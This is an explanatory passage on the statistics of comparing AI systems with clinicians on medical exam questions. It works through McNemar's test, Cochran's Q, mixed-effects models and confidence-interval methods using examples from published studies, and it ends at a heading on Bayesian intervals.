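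Some papers deal with this by reporting phi, the square root of the chi-square statistic divided by the total number of answers. In the running example, phi is √(1.875/120) = 0.125, which is half of h. Phi is always roughly half of h when the groups are equal in size, but it can be much smaller when they are unequal. *Assessment Study of ChatGPT-3.5's Performance on the Final Polish Medical Examination* (Siebielec, Ordak and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that is now long out of date on 980 questions. The model answered 37.1% of the harder questions correctly and 63.9% of the easier ones, with a p-value below 0.001 and an effect size of 0.14. For the same gap of 27 percentage points, h is 0.54. Phi is low because the groups were so unequal. The published figures imply that only about 7% of the questions can have been in the harder group.

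### Several models and clinician groups at once

The same calculation works for a table with more rows. It gives an overall test of whether all the groups have the same underlying accuracy. *Large language models in radiology exams*, a 2026 study, compared four LLMs with radiology residents in three years of training. These are the results for its 20 questions on interventional radiology, with the residents' answers pooled by year:

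| Group | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Third-year residents | 115 of 160 | 71.9% |
| Second-year residents | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| First-year residents | 82 of 140 | 58.6% |

The paper reports a test statistic of 18.483 and a p-value of 0.005. Pearson's formula applied to the printed counts gives a slightly higher statistic, 19.1. The test has six degrees of freedom, one fewer than the seven groups.

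The p-value of 0.005 is evidence against the null hypothesis that all seven groups are equally accurate. That hypothesis is false if even one group differs, so the result doesn't establish that AI outperformed the residents. Recalculating from the same counts gives a p-value of 0.017 for the three resident groups alone. Comparing the four LLMs with only the third-year residents, excluding the more junior ones, gives 0.48. The significant overall result could therefore be due in large part to differences between junior and senior residents, which have nothing to do with AI.

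To find out which groups differ, researchers have to compare specific pairs or combinations of groups, normally with a stricter significance threshold. It helps to decide in advance which comparison matters. If the question is whether one model outperforms third-year residents, testing that pair is more useful than testing all seven groups together.

### The independence assumption

All these tests assume that the answers are independent, which means that once each group's accuracy is known, whether one answer is correct doesn't help predict whether another is. Siebielec and colleagues' comparison of harder and easier questions nearly meets this assumption, because each question belongs to only one group and contributes one answer.

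Most comparisons of AI with clinicians do not meet the independence assumption, because both sides answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. The two cards for a question therefore tend to match, so shuffling all 120 as if they were unrelated does not imitate chance correctly. Fisher's exact test has the same problem, because "exact" describes only how it calculates the probability. Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, used it to compare pairs of models that had all answered the same 107 questions. ChatGPT-5 got 90 right and Gemini 2.5 got 83, with a reported p-value of 0.297. Pearson's test would give 0.22, but neither calculation takes into account which questions each model missed.

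Repeated ratings also break the assumption of independence. In *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 200 patient questions from an online forum, each with one answer from a doctor and one from a chatbot, and had four ophthalmologists rate every answer. Their chi-square tests used 800 ratings per side, although each side had only 200 answers. Four people judging the same answer will tend to agree. If they always agreed, the 800 ratings would hold no more information than 200, and the chi-square statistic would be four times too large.

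Counting several ratings of one answer as separate evidence tends to make p-values too small, while ignoring that both sides answered the same questions tends to make them too large. Bernstein and colleagues' data have both problems, so it is hard to guess how far off their p-values are. Only the second problem applies in the running example, and McNemar's test corrects for it, but the test requires the results for each question as well as the totals.

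## Which analysis fits when everyone answers the same questions?

When an AI system and a clinician answer the same questions, their results are paired data. On each question, both are right, both are wrong, only the AI system is right, or only the clinician is right. McNemar's test, the usual choice for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only the discordant items, which are the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong.

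A question that both sides got right adds one to each score, and a question that both got wrong adds nothing to either. The analysis can ignore these questions because they don't affect the difference between the scores.

### McNemar's test

Suppose that in the running example the AI system alone was right on 7 questions and the clinician alone on 1. Both were right on 44 and both wrong on 8, which gives the familiar totals of 51 and 45. The exact form of the test has three steps:

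1. Set aside the 52 questions on which the two sides had the same result. This leaves 8 discordant items.
2. If the two sides are equally accurate, each discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences. In one of them no item favours the clinician, and in eight of them exactly one does. The probability of a split at least this favourable to the AI system is therefore 9/256, or 0.035.
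3. Double this to allow for an equally large lead for the clinician. The p-value is 0.070.

The same totals can also come from other pairings:

| Both correct | Only AI system correct | Only clinician correct | Both incorrect | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0.03 |
| 44 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 38 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 0.26 |

In every row, the AI system answered 51 of the 60 questions correctly and the clinician answered 45. In the first row, the clinician missed every question the AI system missed, plus six more, so all six discordant items favour the AI system. The last row is close to what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. In that case, only the AI system would be right on about 13 questions (60 × 0.85 × 0.25), and only the clinician would be right on about 7 (60 × 0.15 × 0.75). The row's p-value is almost the same as the 0.25 from Fisher's exact test for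 two separate sets of questions. If the AI system and the clinician had never missed the same question, the split would be 15 to 9 and the p-value 0.31, so a paired analysis doesn't always give a smaller p-value.

The p-value again does not give the size of the difference. A split of 7 to 1 has a p-value of 0.070 whether it comes from 60 questions or 600, but the gap is 10 percentage points in the first case and 1 point in the second.

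Like Fisher's test, the exact McNemar test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a threshold of 5%, the rate never rose above 3.7%. They prefer the mid-p version, whose false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, although this isn't guaranteed in general. One of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, has a split of 7 to 1. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p-value is 0.039, so the result is significant at 5% only with the mid-p version. Readers can calculate both values if a paper publishes the split.

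### How much does pairing help?

Pairing helps when both sides tend to miss the same questions. Miller shows that it reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two sides' scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Language models tend to miss the same questions as each other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that each solve about half of a set of 164 programming problems. A paired comparison needs a gap of about 8 points to reach significance, compared with about 11 for an unpaired one.

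An AI system and a clinician may have less overlap in the questions they get wrong. In NIST's analysis of 22 LLMs on difficult science questions, the questions that were hard for the models were only weakly related to those that the question writers had labelled as hard. However, *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, a study of 120 ophthalmology questions, found that ChatGPT-4 was more likely to be right on questions that more doctors had answered correctly. Researchers therefore have to estimate the gain from pairing using each study's own data.

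### Why the totals are not enough

Cho and Sekaran (2026), in *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 83 sample questions from the UK specialist examination in neurology. ChatGPT and Gemini each answered 78 correctly, and Claude answered 66. Because ChatGPT and Gemini had the same total, any test based on totals gives the same p-value when each is compared with Claude. For Pearson's test, it is 0.006. The exact McNemar test instead uses the questions that only one model in the pair answered correctly. There were 13 that only ChatGPT got right and 1 that only Claude did, which gives a p-value of 0.0018. For Gemini and Claude, the split was 14 to 2, which gives 0.0042. ChatGPT and Gemini had different results on four questions, which Cho and Sekaran print in full.

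Most papers report less than this. Almomani and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which answered 90 and 83 of 107 questions correctly. From those totals alone, the exact McNemar p-value could be anywhere from 0.016, if Gemini missed every question that ChatGPT missed, to about 0.35, if the two never missed the same question.

Even the original researchers may be unable to recover the pairing later. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, compared three LLMs that scored 96%, 95% and 94% on 500 multiple-choice questions. The question-by-question results were missing from the archive when they revised the paper, so they reported the percentages and declined to reconstruct McNemar's test from the totals. They were right to decline, but a spreadsheet with one row per question and one column per respondent would have let them run the test. Researchers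 should publish such a file with every comparison like this, or at least give the four counts for each pair they compare if they cannot.

### Several AI systems at once

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more respondents who all answered the same questions. It tests whether all of them have the same underlying accuracy:

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(C − C̄)² / Σ R(k − R).

Here k is the number of respondents, C is the number of questions a given respondent got right, C̄ is the average of C across respondents, and R is the number of respondents who got a given question right. The first sum runs over respondents and the second over questions. Questions that everyone got right or everyone got wrong add nothing to the second sum and don't affect the result, as in McNemar's test.

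Cho and Sekaran's results can serve as a worked example:

- The scores are 78, 78 and 66, with an average of 74. The squared differences from it are 16, 16 and 64, which add up to 96.
- Multiplying by 3 × 2 gives 576.
- The published splits imply that the three models were not unanimous on 17 questions. Each of these adds 1 × 2 = 2, for a total of 34.
- Q is 576/34 = 16.94, the published value. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.0002.

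An older study, *AI chatbots show promise but limitations on UK medical exam questions* (Sadeq, Ghorab and colleagues, 2024), applied the method to more models. In July 2023, the researchers gave seven chatbots 423 sample questions from UK specialist examinations. The main analysis used the 326 questions that they had not found online or in a common set of training data. Scores ranged from 56.1% for Perplexity to 78.2% for ChatGPT-4, and Q was 68.6 with six degrees of freedom (p < 0.001). All seven chatbots are now out of date, and no clinicians took part.

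As with the chi-square test for several groups, researchers have to follow a significant result with comparisons of specific pairs. Seven chatbots form 21 pairs, and Sadeq and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Seven pairs still differed significantly, with ChatGPT-4 beating each of the other six chatbots and Bing beating Perplexity. The tests used the same standard error for every pair, based on disagreement across all seven chatbots. We can calculate from the published figures that two chatbots had different results on an average of 96 of the 326 questions. Separate McNemar tests would have used the number of questions on which each particular pair differed.

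Cochran's Q can include a clinician as one of the respondents. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* (Kilci, Okyay and colleagues, 2025) compared one emergency physician with three OpenAI models on the same 100 written cases. The physician diagnosed 92 correctly and the models 97, 99 and 99. Q gave a p-value of 0.014. The published lists of errors imply that the discordant cases split 8 to 1 in favour of each of the two best models. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.039 for both comparisons, which was not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.008. Because the physician made only eight errors, a model could have met that threshold only by making none, which would have given a split of 8 to 0 and a p-value of 0.0078. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the models as outperforming the physician in diagnosis.

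### Ratings are not questions

In studies of open-ended answers, several people often grade each answer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, took 239 questions that 100 autistic patients had asked on a Chinese medical website. Each question had an answer from a physician, one from ChatGPT-4 and one from the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. Three senior physicians rated every answer, so each source received 239 × 3 = 717 ratings.

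For correctness, 27.3% of the ratings of physicians' answers were below 4 out of 5. The published 95% interval runs from 24.1% to 30.6%, which would be the correct width if the 717 ratings were independent. But they cover only 239 answers, and ratings of the same answer are not independent, as was also true in the study by Bernstein and colleagues.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. With m ratings per answer, and a correlation of ρ between two ratings of the same answer, it is

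total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For these ratings it lies between 239, if ρ is 1, and 717, if ρ is 0. He and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between graders, of 0.831 for correctness. Using this as ρ gives

717 / (1 + 2 × 0.831) ≈ 269.

The paper doesn't specify whether 0.831 is the reliability of a single rating or of the average of three. If it is the average, ρ is about 0.62 and the effective sample size is about 320. Either way, the interval should extend about 5 points in each direction instead of 3.3. This correction is rough because 0.831 describes the scores from 1 to 5, not the share of scores below 4.

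The questions may also be related, since each patient asked up to three. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. DROP therefore gives only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. Ulutaş and Pekmezci wrote five multiple-choice questions for each of 100 cases and planned to compare scores out of five for each case, which avoids treating the 500 questions as unrelated.

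When each answer has several ratings, the simplest approach is to average them into one score and then compare the AI and the clinicians question by question. Researchers lose little by averaging if they are not interested in the graders themselves.

### Repeated runs of a model

Asking a model the same question several times also produces related answers. Three runs on 60 questions give 180 answers, but entering all 180 in a chi-square test would exaggerate the evidence because they cover only 60 different questions.

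Averaging repeated runs still makes the score more precise. Miller calculates the gain for a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with a single run, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In Wang's programming example, which compares two language models, combining pairing with averaging over many runs reduces the gap needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Clinicians would remember a repeated question, so their inconsistency cannot be averaged out in the same way.

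A majority vote over several runs measures the accuracy of the combined answers, while someone who asks the model once should expect the average accuracy of the runs. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, asked each question three times and counted it as correct if at least two answers were right. On a 21-question quiz, DeepSeek scored 71%, 86% and 76% in the three runs, an average of 78%, but its majority-vote score was 81%.

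Xu and colleagues used the vote to avoid counting related answers separately, but they did count the clinicians' related answers separately. In one examination, 135 clinicians answered 38 questions, and the analysis treated all 5,130 answers as independent. This has little effect on the comparison with a model, because most of the uncertainty there comes from the model's 38 answers. It matters more when they compare clinicians' accuracy on the 14 scenario-based questions and the other 24, because the test treats these as 1,890 and 3,240 independent answers.

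Consistency is not evidence of accuracy. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran three older models 100 times on each of 608 cases with each of five prompts. The consistency of their answers, across runs or across prompts, did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy.

### Mixed-effects models and resampling

Averaging becomes awkward when a study has several clinicians, several runs and some missing answers. A mixed-effects model can analyse all the individual answers together while allowing for the connections between them. A simple version for comparing AI with clinicians is

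log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + AI effect + question effect + clinician effect.

The AI effect is the difference that the study is meant to estimate. The question effect is positive for an easy question and negative for a hard one, and it applies to everyone who answers that question. The clinician effect is positive for clinicians of higher general ability and negative for those of lower ability, and it is absent from the AI system's answers. The model treats the question and clinician effects, called random intercepts, as random draws from wider populations and estimates how much each varies.

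*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* shows why this is useful. Its 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice, before and after seeing an LLM's suggestions, which produced 3,360 diagnoses. The analysis included random intercepts for the physician, the case and each combination of physician and case. The last accounts for the similarity between a physician's two attempts at the same case. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones.

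A mixed-effects model can give an odds ratio much further from 1 than the totals do. Cho and Sekaran's model gave an odds ratio of 0.09 for Claude against ChatGPT, but the totals of 66 and 78 give 0.25. Both are correct. The first compares Claude and ChatGPT on a question of given difficulty, and the second compares them over the whole set. The first is further from 1 when questions vary a lot in difficulty, so it isn't comparable with an odds ratio from a study that used only totals. For one AI system and one clinician who each answered 60 questions once, a mixed-effects model adds little to McNemar's test.

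The bootstrap is an alternative that needs fewer assumptions. A computer draws 60 questions at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and keeps every answer and rating for each question drawn. It recalculates the difference in accuracy and repeats the process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Drawing whole questions is important, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which put each question to models in several wordings, resampled questions rather than individual wordings.

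Researchers can check the results of a mixed-effects model with a bootstrap that resamples the questions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used both methods, with 10,000 bootstrap draws, to compare AI systems' accuracy through a chatbot with their accuracy through a programming interface. In the mixed-effects model, the estimated variance between questions was ten times the variance between systems, so an analysis that ignored the questions would have missed a major source of variation.

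### What should the result apply to?

A study can only measure uncertainty about things that vary within it. It needs many questions if its conclusion is meant to apply to new questions, and many clinicians if the conclusion is meant to apply to clinicians in general. Adding more questions cannot make up for having only a few clinicians.

Suppose five clinicians, instead of one, answer the 60 questions in the running example and get 39, 42, 45, 48 and 51 right. Their average is still 75%. Treating their 300 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points. But the five scores have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the standard error from the choice of clinicians alone is 7.9/√5 = 3.5 points. With so few clinicians, the 95% interval for the average extends almost 10 points either way, even without including uncertainty from the choice of questions. The best of the five also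 matches the AI system's score of 51. When a study has only one clinician, like that of Kilci and colleagues, readers cannot tell whether that clinician is near the top or the bottom of the range.

Researchers sometimes combine several clinicians' answers by majority vote so that they can use McNemar's test. The result then applies to panels of that size, which may be more accurate than most of their members. To compare the AI system with a typical clinician instead, researchers can score the system 1 or 0 on each question and subtract the share of clinicians who answered correctly. The average of these differences is the gap in accuracy, and resampling the questions gives its uncertainty. If the conclusion is also meant to apply to other clinicians, researchers need to resample the clinicians too.

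The same reasoning applies to graders. *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance* had five people evaluate answers from three LLMs and a heart specialist. It modeled the evaluators as fixed effects, which adjusts for how strict each one was but does not treat them as a sample of possible evaluators. *Artificial Intelligence as a Support Tool for Preoperative Patient Education in Anesthesiology* used random intercepts for its evaluators, which is appropriate if the result is meant to hold for other evaluators. But a handful of evaluators gives only a rough estimate of how much evaluators in general vary.

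Some studies use an LLM to grade the answers, and the choice of grader adds error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that collecting more questions does not reduce the error that comes from disagreement between such graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same point about the wording of the prompt. In its simulations, confidence intervals that did not account for these choices became less reliable as the number of questions grew, because they narrowed around a score that depended on one prompt and one grader.

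Sometimes only performance on a fixed set of questions matters, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. The only statistical uncertainty in a model's score then comes from variation between runs, so a model that always gave the same answers would have none. Few clinical question sets are like this, because the cases patients present with aren't limited to a published list.

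### When the human figure is only a published average

Many studies recruit no clinicians and take the average human score from an examining body or a question bank. McNemar's test is then impossible, because an average doesn't show which questions each person missed. Researchers usually use a one-sample test instead, as in the Polish cardiology study, which treated the physicians' average as a known value.

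The result depends heavily on which score the researchers treat as exact. Prazeres (2025), in *ChatGPT's Performance on Portuguese Medical Examination Questions*, compared ChatGPT-3.5's score on one half of an examination, 41 out of 75, with the average of the human candidates. The candidates were ahead by 6.04 questions, with a 95% interval of 5.65 to 6.43. The interval is narrow because it includes only variation among the candidates, with the model's 41 taken as exact. If the 75 questions are a sample of those the examiners might have set, the model's score alone is uncertain by about 8 questions either way. The candidates' average would also vary with the questions, which may cancel some of that uncertainty, but the remainder would still be many times larger than the published margin of 0.39 questions either way.

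Researchers can partly solve this problem if the examining body publishes the percentage of candidates who got each question right. They can then subtract that percentage from the model's result on each question, as they would with clinicians they had recruited themselves. *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm* had a human benchmark of this kind. ChatGPT-4 answered 99 of the 120 ophthalmology questions correctly (82.5%), and doctors using the question bank averaged 73.0%. Question-level percentages would give a paired estimate of the 9.5-point gap and of how much it might differ on new questions. They would not show how much individual doctors' scores varied. The doctors also included residents and fellows as well as ophthalmologists, so fully trained specialists may have scored well above 73%.

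## How much uncertainty remains with a few dozen or a few hundred questions?

If an AI system scores 85% on 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying accuracy is about 74% to 92%. If it leads a clinician by 10 percentage points on those questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from a slight lead for the clinician to a lead of more than 20 points for the AI. Statisticians have proposed many formulas for such intervals, and the choice of formula matters most for small question sets and high scores, which are both common in medical comparisons.

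### An interval for one score

The textbook formula, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed score as a proportion and n is the number of items. The AI system's score of 51 out of 60 has a standard error of 4.6 points, so its interval runs from 76.0% to 94.0%. The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. By the central limit theorem, scores on large question sets follow this curve closely. Scores on small sets may not, and for that reason Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred questions.

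The Wald interval is unreliable when a small question set produces a score at or near 100%. If an AI system answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This implies complete certainty, even though a system with an underlying accuracy of 90% would get all 20 right about 12% of the time. With 19 of 20 correct, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

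The Wald formula goes wrong because it uses the observed score to estimate the noise, and an extreme score makes the noise look small. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses the noise expected at each possible accuracy instead. It contains every accuracy p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 20 correct out of 20, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 6.7 points. The observed 100% is 1.5 standard errors away, so 90% is in the interval. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 8.9 points and is 2.2 standard errors away, so it is outside. Solving for the limits gives

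(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 20/23.84, or about 84%.

The table gives both intervals for a score of 80% on question sets of different sizes.

| Questions | Correct | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 60% to 100% | 55% to 93% |
| 25 | 20 | 64% to 96% | 61% to 91% |
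| 60 | 48 | 70% to 90% | 68% to 88% |
| 100 | 80 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 85% | 75% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 78% to 82% | 77% to 82% |

A score of 80% on 25 questions is consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 61%, which would fail the Israeli specialist examinations, to 91%. The width of this range shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions.

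At 80% accuracy, the two formulas differ by only a few points. Their reliability differs much more at the higher accuracies that good clinicians and recent AI systems often reach. Suppose a system's underlying accuracy is 95% and it answers 60 questions. Based on the binomial distribution, the Wald interval would contain the true accuracy in only 81% of such studies, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval. The Wald interval misses whenever the system makes no errors or just one, which happens 19% of the time.

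### An interval for the difference

Intervals for the two separate scores don't show how far apart the AI system and the clinician are. For that we need an interval for the difference. Suppose again that each side answered its own set of 60 questions. A method that the statistician Robert Newcombe published in 1998 builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals:

1. The Wilson interval is 73.9% to 91.9% for the AI system and 62.8% to 84.2% for the clinician.
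2. The lower limit allows for the AI system being worse than its score and the clinician being better. The AI system's lower limit is 11.1 points below its score, and the clinician's upper limit is 9.2 points above. These distances combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle: √(11.1² + 9.2²) = 14.4. Subtracting this from the observed 10 points gives −4.4.
3. The upper limit allows for the opposite errors. The distances are 6.9 and 12.2 points, which combine to 14.0, so the upper limit is 24.0.

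The interval runs from about 4 points in the clinician's favour to 24 points in the AI system's favour. If both sides had answered 300 questions and their percentages had stayed the same, it would run from 3.6 to 16.3 points in the AI system's favour, so even a few hundred questions would not be enough to distinguish a modest lead from a very large one.

A Wald interval for the difference gives almost the same answer in the running example, −4.2 to 24.2 points. It is unreliable when scores are near 0% or 100%, as it is for a single score. If both sides got 20 out of 20, the Wald interval would run from zero to zero, while Newcombe's would run from −16 to 16 points. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true difference, a rate known as coverage. With 10 observations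 per group, the Wald interval's coverage was usually between 92% and 94%, and lower still for proportions above 95% or below 5%. It generally approached 95% only once there were about 100 per group. Newcombe's interval had acceptable coverage with 40 or more per group, even for proportions near 0% or 100%.

Fagerland and colleagues also describe a simpler remedy, which is to add one correct and one incorrect answer to each side before using the Wald formula. In the running example, the scores become 52 out of 62 and 46 out of 62, and the interval is −4.6 to 23.9 percentage points.

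### When both sides answered the same questions

A similar adjustment works for paired data. Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed it as a method simple enough for an introductory course that performs as well as the best alternatives. *Wald CI BonettPrice paired 2x2* (2024), the documentation for a function in R, gives the steps. Let b be the number of questions that only the AI system got right and c the number that only the clinician got right:

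1. Add 1 to b, 1 to c and 2 to the number of questions. For the 6-to-0 split, the adjusted proportions are 7/62 = 0.113 and 1/62 = 0.016.
2. Subtract one from the other to get the adjusted difference, d = 0.097.
3. Calculate the standard error, √((0.113 + 0.016 − d²)/62) = 0.044.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of d. The interval is 0.011 to 0.183, or 1.1 to 18.3 percentage points.

The other two splits from the running example give quite different intervals, although the totals are still 51 and 45:

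| Only AI system correct | Only clinician correct | 95% interval for the AI system's lead | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.1 to 18.3 points | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.02 to 19.4 points | 0.07 |
| 13 | 7 | −5.0 to 24.3 points | 0.26 |

The interval for the 13-to-7 split is nearly the same as the unpaired one, because that split is close to what unrelated errors would produce. The 7-to-1 interval includes zero by 0.02 points, but the difference is significant under the mid-p version of McNemar's test. This disagreement matters little, since no clinical decision could depend on 0.02 points. Under both methods, almost any lead from zero to 19 points remains plausible.

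Without the added counts, a Wald interval for paired data is unreliable. In *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, Newcombe (1998) compared ten methods across 9,100 combinations of underlying proportions and sample sizes of 10 to 100 pairs. The plain Wald interval averaged 85% coverage. A method based on Wilson intervals, with a correction for the pairing, averaged 97% and never fell below 90%. In one of his examples, where both sides succeed in all 54 pairs, the Wald interval has zero width, while the corrected method's interval extends 6.6 percentage points on either side of zero.

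Intervals derived from the exact McNemar test perform even worse. The usual method treats the number of discordant items as fixed, so with a 6-to-0 split in 60 questions, the upper limit cannot exceed 6/60, or 10 percentage points, which is the observed difference. Newcombe found that this method's average coverage was only 78%.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show that there is no difference

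Many papers plot each side's score with its own interval, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. Overlap does not show that there is no real difference, or even that the difference is non-significant. In the running example, the intervals overlap between about 74% and 84%, and they are the same for all three rows of the table above. Yet for the 6-to-0 split, the interval for the difference excludes zero. Each side's interval is calculated from its score alone, so it cannot reflect which questions both sides got right and which only one did.

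Overlap is also misleading when the two sides answer separate sets of questions. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their margins. In the running example, the Wald margins are about 9 and 11 points, which add up to 20. But the margin for the difference is only √(9² + 11²), or about 14 points, because the two scores are unlikely to both be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. With these margins, a gap of 17 points would be significant even though the intervals overlap. If the two margins are equal, requiring no overlap is equivalent to using a significance threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

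For example, with 160 questions per side and scores of 85% and 75%, the Wilson intervals are 79% to 90% and 68% to 81%. These intervals overlap, but Newcombe's interval for the difference is 1.2 to 18.6 percentage points, and Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.025.

The same thing happens in the study by Kilci and colleagues, where the emergency physician diagnosed 92 of 100 cases correctly and the two best models 99 each. The Wilson intervals overlap, at 85.0% to 95.9% for the physician and 94.6% to 99.8% for each model. But the Bonett–Price interval for the difference, based on the 8-to-1 split in cases that only the model or only the physician diagnosed correctly, is 0.6 to 13.1 percentage points, which excludes zero. This interval is not adjusted for the study's multiple comparisons.

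The reverse inference is safer. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the interval for the difference will nearly always exclude zero.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows how little people can learn from such plots by eye. He had a small language model classify 120 customer support messages using eight different prompts, then repeatedly drew 20 of the messages as if they were the whole test. Someone who chose the prompt with the highest score would have picked an inferior one in 43% of draws. Someone who looked for a gap between error bars of one standard error would have found one in only 0.1% of draws.

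### How the methods perform on small question sets

Nobody knows the true accuracy in a real study, so researchers check intervals by simulation. They choose a true accuracy, generate many sets of answers from it, calculate an interval for each set and count how many intervals contain the chosen accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated this five times. The 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the observed answers, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and intervals from a simple Bayesian method contained it close to 95% of the time at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which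 are based on the exact binomial distribution, were wider than necessary.

They therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score. They argue that these are about as easy to calculate as the Wald interval and no worse on large sets, so researchers don't have to decide how many questions are enough for the Wald interval's assumptions to hold. The "few hundred" in the paper's title is deliberately vague, because the number depends on the problem.

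Arawjo (September 2026) tested more methods and focused on sets of 15 to 100 items. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value in his simulations of right-or-wrong answers.

| Items | One score: Wald | One score: bootstrap | One score: Wilson | Paired difference: bootstrap | Paired difference: Bonett–Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 62.9% | 99.2% |
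| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 76.4% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 88.6% | 96.7% |

At 100 items, the Wald interval does slightly worse in Arawjo's simulations than in those by Bowyer and colleagues, probably because seven of the twelve true accuracies that Arawjo used for single scores were at most 10% or at least 90%. Medical question sets often produce scores above 90%, so his choice is relevant to them.

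He recommends the Wilson interval for one score and the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. With the 6-to-0 split, for example, resampling the 60 questions can never produce one that only the clinician got right, because the original set contains none. We calculate that a simple bootstrap interval would run from 3.3 to 18.3 points, compared with 1.1 to 18.3 for the Bonett–Price interval. The bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width for a score of 20 out of 20.

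The warning needs some qualification because the simulated pairs included very lopsided patterns of disagreement, which Arawjo chose as a stress test. When he drew small samples from real AI benchmark results instead, the paired bootstrap's coverage was 83% with 15 items, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. The shortfall was also much smaller for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as an average of several ratings. The bootstrap is still useful for studies with several clinicians and repeated runs, which the Bonett–Price formula cannot handle. With a few dozen questions, though, its interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

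The software that accompanies the paper, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this floor as only loosely informed by the simulations, in which false alarms were hardest to control without losing power at 15 items. The floor is a minimum for trusting the method, but 15 questions may still be too few to learn much, since a score of 12 out of 15 has a Wilson interval of 55% to 93%.

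### What does a Bayesian interval add?

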